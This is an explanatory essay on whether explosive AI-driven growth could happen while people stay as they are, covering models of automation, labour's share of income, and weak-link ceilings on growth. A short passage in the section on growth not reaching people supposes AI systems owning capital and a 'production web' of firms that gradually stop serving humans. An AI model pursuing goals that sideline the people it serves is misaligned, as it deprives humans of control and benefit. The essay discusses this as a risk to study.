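# Can very high growth from advanced AI come without changing what humans are?

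## What growth, identity change and separability mean here

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might make the world economy grow many times faster than it does now. Some people who expect this also expect it to change what humans are, by altering their bodies, creating machine minds or ending the need for human work. Others think a society could gain the wealth without changing its people. The question is whether a country's economy could grow at 30% a year while its people stay recognisably as they are.

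Guyana, a South American country of about 800,000 people, has already had very high growth while its people have plainly stayed the same sort of people, though the growth came from oil rather than AI. It began producing oil in December 2019, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) put its growth from 2022 to 2024 at an average of 47% a year, the highest in the world. Aris (2026), in *Guyana's oil boom has lifted it past the US*, reported that output per head had risen from around $13,000 in 2019 to more than $80,000, adjusted for inflation and living costs. Yet according to the World Bank's *Guyana*, a briefing from April 2026, over 70% of working-age people live in rural areas, farming, forestry and fishing still provide many of the jobs, and life expectancy is about 70.

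Guyana's case settles less than it seems to, because the country grew by selling oil to a much larger world economy, and the world as a whole has no outside customer. The economy apart from oil grew far more slowly, by 12.3% in 2023 and 13.8% in 2024 on the World Bank's figures, and total growth had dropped to 15.4% by 2025. Nobody knows how much of the money has reached ordinary households, because the government has published no official poverty estimates since production began. The harder question is about growth at this pace across the whole world, lasting much longer than three years and driven by machines instead of oil.

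### How fast, and growth of what

A quantity that grows by a constant fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is 35 years at 2% growth, about 7 at 10%, and about 2.6 at 30%. The world economy is near the slow end of this range. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the IMF's October forecast is for 3.1% growth in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. At 3.1%, the world economy would double in about 23 years.

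Very high growth has no agreed threshold. About 10% a year is a reasonable floor, since national economies sometimes reach it. China, South Korea and others had periods of double-digit growth while they caught up with richer countries. The IMF expects Taiwan to grow 10.7% in 2026 because of its sales to the AI industry, according to Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28*.

Explosive growth is much faster. It means that gross world product, the combined output of all countries, grows by 30% a year or more, so the world economy doubles in under three years. The threshold comes from Davidson (2021), *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Davidson chose it as roughly ten times the present rate and used past technologies to show what living through such growth would be like. Electrification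 took Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950, but would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. Going from the first commercial mobile phone, in 1983, to 3.5 billion smartphone users would have taken four years.

Other writers set slightly different thresholds for explosive growth. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) require that world output in a given year exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 60, a rebound to 90 would be 50% growth, but it wouldn't count because output would still be below its earlier peak. In their debate *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu also set a minimum duration, requiring growth at ten times the average rate of the past century for at least a decade. Clancy estimates that even 20% annual growth for ten years would produce as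 much progress as about 90 years at the usual 2%.

How long the growth lasts matters a great deal. People could probably keep their habits through a single year of 30% growth, but thirty-five years of it would multiply output by nearly ten thousand, and it is much harder to say what would stay the same.

Forecasts of growth from AI vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several. The lowest is a boost of about 0.12% a year for ten years. In another scenario, growth climbs steadily to 18% a year by 2045, and in the fastest, which follows the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, it reaches 30% in 2028. Most of the worry about human identity concerns the higher forecasts.

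All these figures are for gross domestic product (GDP) or its worldwide sum, adjusted for inflation. GDP is the money value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. As the IMF's *Measuring GDP* explains, it includes some things that are not sold, such as defence and state education, but omits unpaid work. GDP counts the full value of a loaf that a baker sells, but only the ingredients if he bakes it for his family. It also counts output in the country where it is produced, whoever owns the factory or the oil well. Guyana's GDP therefore overstates the income that stays in the country, because investors take some of the oil proceeds abroad.

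GDP is a poor measure of how well people live, and an even poorer one of what they are like. It leaves out leisure, environmental damage and who gets the income. Kroese (2024), in *GDP in the Future*, notes that $100 spent on a lawsuit counts as much as $100 spent on concert tickets. GDP also misses much of the benefit of cheap or free digital services. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the value that American consumers got from generative AI, beyond what they paid, at $116 billion in July 2025 and $183 billion in July 2026. Most of this value lies outside GDP.

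The way GDP is measured therefore allows growth and human change to happen separately, regardless of any argument about AI. Companies' purchases of machinery count towards GDP, so an economy could in principle grow at 30% a year largely by building machines that build more machines, with little of the result reaching households. A nation could also change its religion, or its whole idea of a good life, with little effect on GDP.

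### Four kinds of identity change

"Identity" is too broad a term to be useful unless we separate the kinds of change it covers. The mildest is role change, a change in what people do and what others need them for, while their bodies and minds stay the same. Clancy mentions the dockworkers who once unloaded ships by hand and the human "computers" who did calculations on paper before electronic machines took over. A dockworker who became a delivery driver had a new role but was otherwise the same person.

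Psychological change is a change in people's values, habits of thought or sense of what makes them human. It can be small, as when a woman who grew up counting coins has grandchildren who buy things without looking at the price, or it can spread through whole societies. Davidson points out that since about 1880, people in richer countries have chosen to have fewer children even as they grew wealthier. Some of that may reflect a new view of what a family is for, and some may reflect only new costs and contraceptives. It is hard to tell from the outside how much each contributed, and most claims about psychological change will face the same difficulty.

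Bodily change means using technology to alter human bodies or brains. An everyday example is the cochlear implant, which lets some deaf people hear by stimulating the auditory nerve. It troubles few people outside the deaf community. The disputed cases are greatly extended life, genetic enhancement and brain implants for healthy people.

Population change, by contrast, does not require any individual to change. For example, the families in a fishing village might sell their cottages to people from the city over thirty years. The village would then have different residents, though none of the original villagers would have become a different person. In the AI case, digital minds or other successors would outnumber or replace biological humans. Digital minds are minds that run on computer hardware, whether copied from a human brain or built as AI.

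A posthuman trajectory is a course of events in which bodily or population change goes so far that the leading beings are no longer human in today's sense. It could come about without anyone wanting it. The term is easy to confuse with two outlooks, transhumanism and posthumanism. Transhumanism is the belief that people can and should use science and technology to overcome the limits of their biology, especially ageing and death. Posthumanism, in the strict sense, denies that there is a distinct human form that deserves preserving, and treats the boundary between human and machine as fluid. Both descriptions follow *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026), by the International Theological Commission, a body of Catholic theologians. The document rejects transhumanism as naive and arrogant and posthumanism as escapism, but its distinction between them is useful without those verdicts.

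People can disagree about whether growth changes human identity because they have different kinds of change in mind. Role change is the hardest to avoid. On Davidson's account, AI could drive explosive growth only if it could replace human workers in most jobs, including cutting-edge research and running factories. The world would then no longer need people for most of what they do now. But the account doesn't require brain implants, so any bodily change would have to come about some other way. Psychological change falls between the two. It is fairly likely when lives change so fast, but it depends on how people respond. Whether the population changes depends largely on whether the AI systems doing the work are members of society or equipment, which growth statistics cannot determine.

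History gives some support to treating the kinds of identity change separately. Davidson (2021) reports in the full version of *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and then only a few hundred to reach 3%. As growth sped up a hundredfold, foragers gave way to farmers, and farmers to clerks and programmers. People's roles changed almost beyond recognition and their outlooks changed too, but medicine repaired human bodies and hardly redesigned them. However, the early data are very uncertain, and none of the past accelerations came from machines that could replace human thought, so it would be rash to rely heavily on this precedent.

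### Three senses of "separable"

Two outcomes are separable when people can have one without the other. Here "can" could mean that the combination is possible, that it would last, or that a particular person or institution could bring it about. Suppose that every shop in a town closes on Sundays. The arrangement is possible, since it exists, but it may not last. If one shopkeeper opens and takes the others' trade, the rest will soon open too. No single shopkeeper could then restore Sunday closing by shutting his own shop, though the town council could do it with a by-law.

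High growth and unchanged people are possible together if some society could have both, even briefly. The combination is stable if a society could keep both for generations without strong pressure to give one up. It is open to choice if somebody could bring it about or keep it by deciding to. A stable combination could still be beyond anyone's power to choose, if a society could only arrive at it by luck. Guyana is evidence that the combination is possible for one small country, but not that it is stable or open to choice.

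Whether a change is "open to choice" depends on who is choosing. A person can turn down a brain implant, but cannot decide whether employers will keep hiring people without one. A community, such as a religious order, can make rules for its members for as long as they stay. A state can legislate for everyone in its territory, but not for people in a rival state. Humanity as a whole could decide for everyone, but no institution has the authority to act on its behalf. Erdil and Besiroglu judge that holding back growth by regulation would generally take lasting global coordination, and perhaps control over many scattered actors, which may not be feasible. A worldwide ban on a profitable alteration of human beings might face the same problem.

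### Four imagined societies

Growth and identity change give four combinations, and none of them is hard to imagine.

| | People much as they are now | People changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Very high or explosive growth** | A republic of shareholders. Automated factories and laboratories double output every three years. Citizens live on dividends, bring up children, quarrel about football and die in their nineties. | A city of copies. Output doubles just as fast, and most of the inhabitants are digital minds. The few remaining biological humans live in a quiet suburb. |
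| **Ordinary growth or none** | A country much like today's rich ones. Output grows 2% a year, and people work, retire and grow old as their parents did. | An island of the long-lived. The economy has stood still for a century, but a cheap genetic treatment lets the islanders live to 150, and they marry, learn and mourn differently. |

The long-lived island is included because it is easy to forget that people may alter themselves even if growth never speeds up. Psychological change without faster growth has real examples. Davidson notes that world economic growth seems to have slowed in the thousand years after 1 CE. During those centuries, Christianity and Islam profoundly changed the inner lives of a large part of humanity.

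The republic of shareholders is the society that hopeful people have in mind. Its citizens have the same bodies, population and, we assume, values as before, but hardly anyone needs their labour. It therefore belongs in the left-hand column only if we don't count a change of role as a change of identity.

### What might tie growth to identity change

Whether such a republic is possible, would last, or could be chosen depends on eight mechanisms. Some weaken the link between growth and identity change, while others strengthen it.

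- Automation could let output grow through more and better machines, with no need for more or better people.
- Bottleneck work, meaning tasks that must expand or become ever more costly if output is to keep growing, could hold growth down wherever people insist on keeping such tasks for themselves.
- The merge, in which people join their minds to AI by implant, uploading or close dependence, could become the price of keeping pace with machines.
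- The loss of necessary work could unsettle people who have drawn their sense of who they are from being useful.
- Wealth could lead people to buy longer lives and altered bodies simply because they want them and can at last afford them.
- The AI workforce could itself amount to a new population, if the systems in it turn out to be minds that count.
- Riches could wear away the customs of a community that accepted the money and meant to change nothing else.
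- Competition could reward whoever gives up the most of the old human ways, until those who would rather keep them have no real say.

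## How machines could drive growth while people stay as they are

An economy grows when it has more workers, more equipment per worker, or better ways of doing things. So far, humans have been the workers and have come up with nearly all the ideas. If machines could do both, output could rise very fast without people becoming smarter, faster or more numerous. This is the best economic reason to think that high growth is possible without changing people.

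### Why human labour limits growth today

Suppose a bakery has four bakers and four ovens. The owner can spend this year's profit on two more ovens, but they will add little bread if nobody is there to work them. She can hire a baker from another shop, but the world as a whole can't hire from elsewhere. Its supply of workers depends on how many children people had twenty years ago.

Economists call capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) accumulable because an economy can make more of it by reinvesting what it produces. Labour is a main source of output but can't be accumulated in this way, and Erdil and Besiroglu think this combination makes it special. According to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's 2023 review of economists' models, labour therefore holds output back at present, because labour and capital complement each other and labour is the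 scarcer of the two. Rich countries have kept growing because new technology makes each worker about 2% more productive every year.

AI that could do any worker's job would be both labour and capital. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call it artificial labour. It works as a person does, but a firm can buy it, own it and add to it like any other equipment. In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek consider, machines replace people perfectly and output is Y = AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are the output of each machine and each worker. Workers still add to output, but machines can produce without them. If each machine produces half its own value in a year and the owners put three-fifths of that into new machines, the stock of machines grows by 30% a year, ignoring wear, with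 no new inventions or extra workers.

### Three arguments for explosive growth, and the odds

Erdil and Besiroglu give three arguments that AI of this kind could bring explosive growth. In one, more output pays for more AI workers, some of them do research, and their discoveries raise output again. Ideas get harder to find, so a 1% rise in research effort raises American productivity by only about 0.32% in the long run. Even so, growth keeps accelerating as long as doubling both the machines and the AI workers, with no new ideas, raises output by at least 60%. The usual assumption is 100%, since two identical factories make twice as much as one.

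Another argument is that growth could speed up without new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough to copy. Erdil and Besiroglu take an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and calculate from hardware prices that an AI equal to one worker would cost about $15,000. At that cost, their model gives growth above 30% a year if the economy saves at least a fifth of its income, as Western countries often have. The result depends heavily on the brain estimate. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, the AI costs ten times as much, and the economy would have to save everything it earned. But on their figures hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, which would offset the higher cost in a little over eight years.

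The last argument is that output could make a single large jump. Suppose machines take over nine-tenths of all tasks and can do them in almost unlimited quantity, while people move into the remaining tenth. With a plausible figure for how much the remaining tasks limit total output, output rises a hundredfold. Whether this counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. Growth would be 58% a year if the rise took ten years, but only 12% if it took forty.

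They then consider nine objections and judge each "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth by itself. Regulation is among the more serious objections. Governments could restrict the training of AI or ban it from certain jobs, but the reward for defying the restrictions would be enormous. Britain once banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers carried machines and blueprints abroad from the 1780s until it gave up the policy in the 1840s.

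Land and energy could also run short, but only about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable land is built up, and people use roughly a thousandth as much energy as arrives in sunlight. Even if land use had to rise in proportion to output, output could still grow more than fiftyfold, which would take about sixteen years at 30% a year. Automation might also be slow because some tasks, perhaps those that need skilled hands, turn out to be far harder to automate than others. Or AI systems might remain too unreliable to work unsupervised, so that firms keep people in charge of them and move at a human pace.

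Although each of the nine obstacles is unlikely, their combined probability can still be substantial. Erdil and Besiroglu assume AI that can do nearly all work. On that assumption, they conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and that odds below 20% would be unreasonably low. When Trammell and Korinek revised their review in September 2025, economic statistics showed no sign of a shift to explosive growth. Growth was not rising, and labour and capital still complemented each other. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an acceleration that begins with automated research would give little warning in these statistics.

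### Restrepo's model, step by step

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the clearest account of how a growing economy could stop needing people. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that the world develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with computers, including physical work through computer-controlled machines. He also assumes that compute, the total processing power available, keeps growing without limit.

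People or compute can do any kind of work. The amount done is X = L + Q/α, where L is the number of people doing it, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to match one person. If it takes five units of compute to match one proofreader, three proofreaders and ten units of compute do the work of five proofreaders.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed amount without limiting growth. His examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, feeding people, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. He suggests that crafts, hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

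He shows that machines eventually enter all the bottleneck work. If people kept power line repair to themselves while computers did everything else, the rest of the economy would grow but the number of repairers would not. Each repair would become more valuable until it was worth using compute to repair lines too, however much compute that took. People might go on working beside the machines, but they would no longer limit growth. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human because compute is more valuable elsewhere.

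At that point the relation between people and machines changes from multiplication to addition. If all work is bottleneck work and everyone has the same skills, output becomes

Y = A(Q + cH)

where Q is total compute, H is the number of workers, c is the compute needed to replicate one worker at the most demanding task he or she can do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. A worker contributes exactly as much as the compute that he or she saves. As Q grows and cH stays put, output comes to grow at the same rate as compute.

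Science adds a second source of growth. Restrepo lets computers do research as well, and uses a number β for how quickly ideas become harder to find. In the long run the level of technology rises in proportion to Q^(1/β), and that technology makes every unit of compute in production more useful. Multiplying the two effects gives output proportional to Q^(1 + 1/β), so the growth rates obey

g_Y = g_Q(1 + 1/β)

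If compute grows 20% a year and β is 2, output grows 20% × 1.5 = 30% a year, which just reaches the threshold for explosive growth. Twenty percentage points come from more machines and ten from better technology. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that corresponds to a β of about 3. At that value, the same growth in compute raises output by about 27% a year, and compute would have to grow 22.5% a year for output growth to reach 30%.

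The growth is steady rather than ever faster because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given and does not let output feed back into it. The figure of 20% a year is at the low end of the historical growth rate of general computing power, which Growiec and Prettner (2026) put at 20–30% in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They expect output growth to rise towards that rate once computers can do all the essential work. But chips need factories, electricity and metal, and a formula that takes compute as given does not show whether the supply of these inputs could keep up.

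### Could machines multiply that fast?

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calculates the fastest rate at which the physical economy could reproduce itself if robots did all the work. The calculation uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the steel that car plants buy and the ore and electricity that steelworks buy. With the production methods of 2017 and no new technology, output would double about once a year.

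*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a technical post on the same analysis, adds the complications one at a time for plants that run around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money to build and run | 0.9 years |
| Mining becomes more expensive and other energy replaces fossil fuels | 1.0 years |
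| New equipment and buildings take time to complete | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

An economy that doubles every 2.2 years grows about 37% a year. In another of Binder's cases, the economy reinvests half its output, and both total output and the goods and services going to people double every 20 months. This case is close to the republic of shareholders imagined earlier.

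Binder measures physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, because prices would change so drastically. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up about 17% of output, compared with 1% in ours. Getting there would take years, with electricity generation needing about four years for its first doubling. Readers of the post also argued over chip factories, which one commenter expected to hold up growth after a few doublings because they are so complex. The calculation is persuasive for steel and concrete but less so for the most intricate products.

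### Wages and labour's share

In Restrepo's model, people can in principle still earn a living by working. A worker's pay settles at or below the cost of the compute that could do the same job. Since compute is never free, wages don't fall to zero. But they stop rising with output, and nearly all the new income goes to whoever owns the computers.

Restrepo gives an upper limit for labour's share of income: the compute value of all human work divided by the sum of that value and total compute. He estimates that the human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the lower figure, and with all 8 billion people counted as workers, human work is equivalent to 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second.

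| Total compute (operations a second) | Upper limit on labour's share of income |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ (Restrepo's figure for today) | over 99.99% |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 50% |
| 10²⁷ | 7.4% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.008% |

The limit has no effect today, because all the world's computers together match only a tiny fraction of its human brains. How soon it would matter depends on how fast compute grows. Trammell and Korinek report that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million simulated brains at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, or 10²² in total, and that this stock had been doubling about every ten months. At that pace it would reach the 50% row in about 11 years, while at 20% a year it would take about 49. Using 10¹⁸ operations for the brain would multiply every figure for human work by a hundred and make the dates later, but the share would still eventually go to zero.

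Workers could earn a vanishing share of income without becoming poor. Restrepo proves that if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could always cut themselves off and produce as they used to. Trammell and Korinek find that if land or other natural resources are also scarce, and machines can replace people perfectly, wages fall towards zero even as output grows. Small differences between what people and machines do well could prevent this.

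How pay changes during the transition depends on whether compute or software limits automation. Restrepo finds that if compute is scarce, pay changes gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and automation has to wait for advances in software, a profession can lose its scarcity value as soon as AI learns the last task that only its members could do.

There is a reasonable argument that labour's share would not vanish. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* supposes that people want both machine-made goods (K) and human services (L), with satisfaction equal to 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)). People in this example can live very well without human services, but as they get more machine goods, each extra one becomes nearly worthless to them. With one unit of human services, labour's share of spending is about 52% when K is 5 and about 99% when K is 10.

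Restrepo would answer that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch, and he asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist over a tireless team of artificial ones. I doubt that economics can settle this, but the answer affects growth. When 99% of spending goes on a fixed supply of human services, a 30% rise in machine goods adds only about 0.3% to measured output, so an economy like Forethought's keeps its people in demand but doesn't keep growing explosively.

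### Who would buy it all?

A common objection is that people without jobs would have no money, so the factories would have no customers and growth would stop. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day.

The objection doesn't show that such growth is impossible, because income that no longer goes to workers goes to the owners of machines, who can spend it. If an economy produces 100 units, all belonging to owners, they can consume 50 and buy 50 units' worth of new machines. Everything is then sold even though nobody earns a wage. The owners could even consume nothing, while steelworks and robot makers sold to each other. This is the case in the top row of a calculation like Binder's, where household consumption is zero and the economy grows fastest.

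The objection has more force during the transition. Workers may stop spending before owners have found enough to invest in, and sales would then fall. Some models exclude this by assumption. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) keeps output at its full potential throughout, and acknowledges that this rules out the recession that many writers on job losses fear most. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, takes the danger seriously but thinks governments have remedies, such as a public investment fund that gives everyone a share of the growing income from capital.

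Edhan and Hellman look at saving instead of spending. Automation needs investment, and part of the money comes from workers' savings, which automation may itself reduce. They define "breakaway" as the point where savings from capital and artificial labour can pay for further automation without workers' savings. If continued automation costs 30 units a year and the owners of capital and artificial labour save half their income, an income of 40 units gives them 20 in savings, and workers must supply the other 10. An income of 70 gives them 35, which covers the whole cost. Before breakaway, very fast automation could run short of funds by reducing workers' savings, but afterwards it could continue however little workers earned.

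That leaves the question of why anyone would keep building machines to build machines if no person wanted the product. Others in the same discussion suggested arms races and grand ideological projects, which have no natural limit. Binder expects companies and countries to reinvest most of their output to avoid falling behind. The reader who had asked about the cars replied that these were rather special cases. He had a point, since people who were firmly in control and had all they wanted could let growth slow down.

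### Growth that does not reach people

If factories can grow by selling to each other, growth doesn't prove that people are better off. Suppose output rises a hundredfold while the share that reaches people falls from 100% to 0.5%. People would then have half as much as before. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that output can speed up while wages, status and people's claims on what the economy produces all decline.

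*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a dual economy in which AI systems own capital and respect human property, but humans gain nothing from the acceleration in growth. The human part of the economy continues at its old slow pace, with its old factories and offices, while the AI part speeds up. Growiec and Prettner therefore argue that whether humans benefit depends on whether the goals of the most powerful AI systems are compatible with human flourishing. They borrow earlier writers' idea of a "production web" of companies that operate without people and gradually stop serving them.

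Full automation could also have the opposite result, with people producing nothing themselves but still deciding everything that gets produced. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) treats purchases as a kind of vote on what the economy should make, and suggests that the vote would be fairer if every consumer had the same basic income.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare four ways to get the income to people: cash payments, free public services, state investment funds and giving each citizen shares to own. They argue that these differ mainly in how much control people get over the machines as well as the money. Cash payments last only as long as the state keeps making them. Trammell and Ho do not think such payments must collapse, because rich countries already support many people whose labour they don't need, especially the old. Binder is more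 worried, because governments funded by oil can already ignore their citizens, and full automation could put every government in that position.

### What growth requires of human bodies

None of these models includes changes to human bodies as an input to growth. They include machines, compute, technology, sometimes land, and a number of workers with the skills people have now. Growth comes from adding machines. In these models, growth can therefore be very high while people's bodies stay the same. The population can also stay biological, provided that machines count as equipment rather than as part of the population.

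If an implant made every worker ten times as capable, the term cH in Restrepo's formula, Y = A(Q + cH), would become ten times larger. Output would jump if human work still made up much of the total. But the long-run growth rate would not change, because it depends only on compute and on how hard ideas are to find, so the economy would not need the implant to keep growing. With compute growing at 20% a year, the tenfold improvement would delay the decline in labour's share by less than 13 years.

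People's roles could still change. Restrepo leaves room for familiar jobs in hospitality or live performance, but concludes that in such a world workers "would not be missed". The equations don't cover how people would react to this or who would govern them. In Restrepo's model, output would grow at the same rate even if workers lost their religion, stopped having children or spent their lives in virtual worlds.

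All of it rests on machines taking over every bottleneck, including any that people would rather keep for themselves.

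## What growth costs if people keep the key tasks

Many people who want growth without changing what humans are also want people to keep deciding what machines do and checking how they do it. They want a human judge to pass sentence, a human engineer to approve the reactor design and a human board to choose what a company builds. In Restrepo's model of a growing economy, machines eventually work on every task that growth needs. If people keep some of those tasks, they will lose some growth, perhaps very little and perhaps almost all of it.

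How much growth is lost depends on whether the rest of the economy needs more and more of the work that people keep. In the San Francisco Fed talk *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones remarks that his phone can beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, yet human chess has never been more popular. Keeping chess for people doesn't slow growth, because other production doesn't depend on the result of a game. But suppose that every new power station needs a human engineer's approval, and that the world's engineers can review 200 designs a year. The world then gets at most 200 new power stations a year, however many robots are available to build them.

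### Weak links

A task like the engineer's approval is a weak link: it limits total output however good the other tasks become. Economists also call such tasks "O-rings", after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts that the seals turned brittle in the cold on launch day in 1986 and leaked. The shuttle exploded, and better computers on board would not have prevented it.

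Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the idea to computing. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix (a standard calculation on a table of numbers) instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Jones thinks these inventions may only have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may do the same.

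So far AI has improved much faster than the economy. Jones notes in slides for a May 2026 talk that Claude Opus 4.5, since overtaken by newer models, did better than any human on a two-hour coding exam set by its maker, Anthropic. World output is still growing at only about 3% a year. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas found no gains from AI in earlier economic data but saw signs of them in revised data by March 2026. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* argues that any lasting effect would probably take years to show up in output. Weak links would produce this gap between AI progress and economic growth, but at this stage so would an ordinary delay.

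### Jones and Tonetti's model

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to quantify weak links. It models the economy as a fixed set of tasks, all of them essential. Firms use either workers or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper. Machines improve faster than people do, so they take over one task after another. These include research tasks, so automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation.

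How much the remaining human tasks limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. When σ is zero, it can't make up for it at all, just as extra left shoes can't make up for missing right ones. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if one task is done infinitely well. When σ is above one, no task is essential.

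Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They base this partly on studies of how easily firms replace workers with equipment, which give estimates from about 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits because the estimates also include firms' freedom to automate new tasks. They also note that computing's share of income in American business fell from about 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace everything else, firms would have spent a larger share of their income on them.

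To measure how fast automation has progressed, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines did. Its answers put the machines' share of tasks in American private business at about a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023. From this they calculate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that if businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, the country would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth. They themselves call the measurement of automation "heroic". If the true pace was half what ChatGPT reported, the machines' minimum lead falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

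They then run the model forward in two versions. In the first, AI continues the past pattern of automation. Growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than on the old trend. In the second, machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. If machines eventually take over every essential task, income in this version becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which is best read as the point where the model stops being usable.

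Jones and Tonetti also try a case in which machines can never do the last 3% of tasks. In the slower version, this makes no visible difference for 75 years, but growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at a given task. To justify such a low rate, they ask how much better a graduate today would be than one in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer. The arithmetic is the same if machines could do the last tasks but people never let them, so this is the relevant case for anyone who wants people to keep certain tasks permanently.

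### Free software

Suppose AI made software, which is about 2% of American output, free and unlimited tomorrow. Jones and Tonetti calculate that total output would rise by about 2% with an elasticity of one half, and by less than 1% with their preferred 0.3. The gain would be small because people would still be short of other things, such as houses, nurses and electricity.

They repeat the exercise for all work a person could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of output. If machines did this work infinitely well, output would rise by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist reports a similar calculation from Jones's published essay, in which cognitive work makes up half of all inputs and the gain is 19%. The formula gives 19% at an elasticity of 0.2.

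These gains are so small partly because the exercise assumes that machines take on no new tasks. Free software raises output by 2% if it does only the work that software does now. If it could also run a robot that rewires old houses, rewiring would become free too, and the calculation would have to be redone with a larger share for the free tasks. The exercise is therefore a good guide to the value of having more of what machines already do, but not to the value of new abilities.

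### The ceiling

By the same reasoning, growth is limited in an economy where people keep some of the essential tasks. The limit is like that on a ten-hour journey with eight hours on a train and two on foot. If the train became instantaneous, the journey would still take two hours, so the traveller could go at most five times as fast.

With an elasticity of one half, output behaves in exactly this way. Let s be the share of output that comes from the tasks machines take over, and 1 − s the share from the tasks people keep. Machines multiply the amount of their tasks by m, and people multiply the amount of theirs by k. Total output then changes from Y₀ to Y, where

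Y₀/Y = s/m + (1 − s)/k

As m grows without limit, s/m approaches zero. If people do the same amount as before, k is 1, and output reaches at most 1/(1 − s) times its old level.

Suppose that unaltered people keep tasks worth 20% of output, so that s is 0.8. If machines do ten times as much of everything else, total output grows 3.6-fold. If they do a hundred times as much, it grows 4.8-fold. Output can't grow more than fivefold, however much the machines do, and an economy growing at 30% a year would reach that limit in about six years. The 20% is an illustration, since the real figure would depend on which tasks a society decided to keep.

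For other elasticities, the ceiling is k × (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). The table shows how far it moves when k is 1.

| Elasticity (σ) | Ceiling if people keep 20% | Time to reach it at 30% a year | Ceiling if people keep 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 times today's output | 1.5 years | 2.1 times |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 2.6 years | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 5 times | 6 years | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 125 times | 18 years | 8,000 times |
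| 1 or more | none | – | none |

The elasticity matters more than the share. At 0.3, explosive growth would end in less than three years, but at 0.75 it could last for most of a generation. The estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite run up to 0.7 and come from an economy in which machines could do far less, so no single row deserves much trust.

The ceiling would also be higher if the people and equipment no longer needed elsewhere moved into the kept tasks. If they were as good at those tasks as the people and equipment already there, the amount of human work in them would rise fivefold in the 20% example. At an elasticity of one half, the ceiling would then rise from five to 25 times today's output, and growth at 30% a year could last about 12 years. The assumption of equal skill is generous, because a redundant lorry driver can't quickly become a judge or a reactor engineer.

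After that, output can grow only as fast as k, the amount that people get done in the tasks they keep. If k grows at Jones and Tonetti's 0.5% a year, the ceiling on output takes 139 years to double. For output to keep growing explosively, at 30% a year, k would have to grow that fast too. A safety engineer who approved ten designs this year would have to approve about 138 a year a decade from now, with the same brain and working day.

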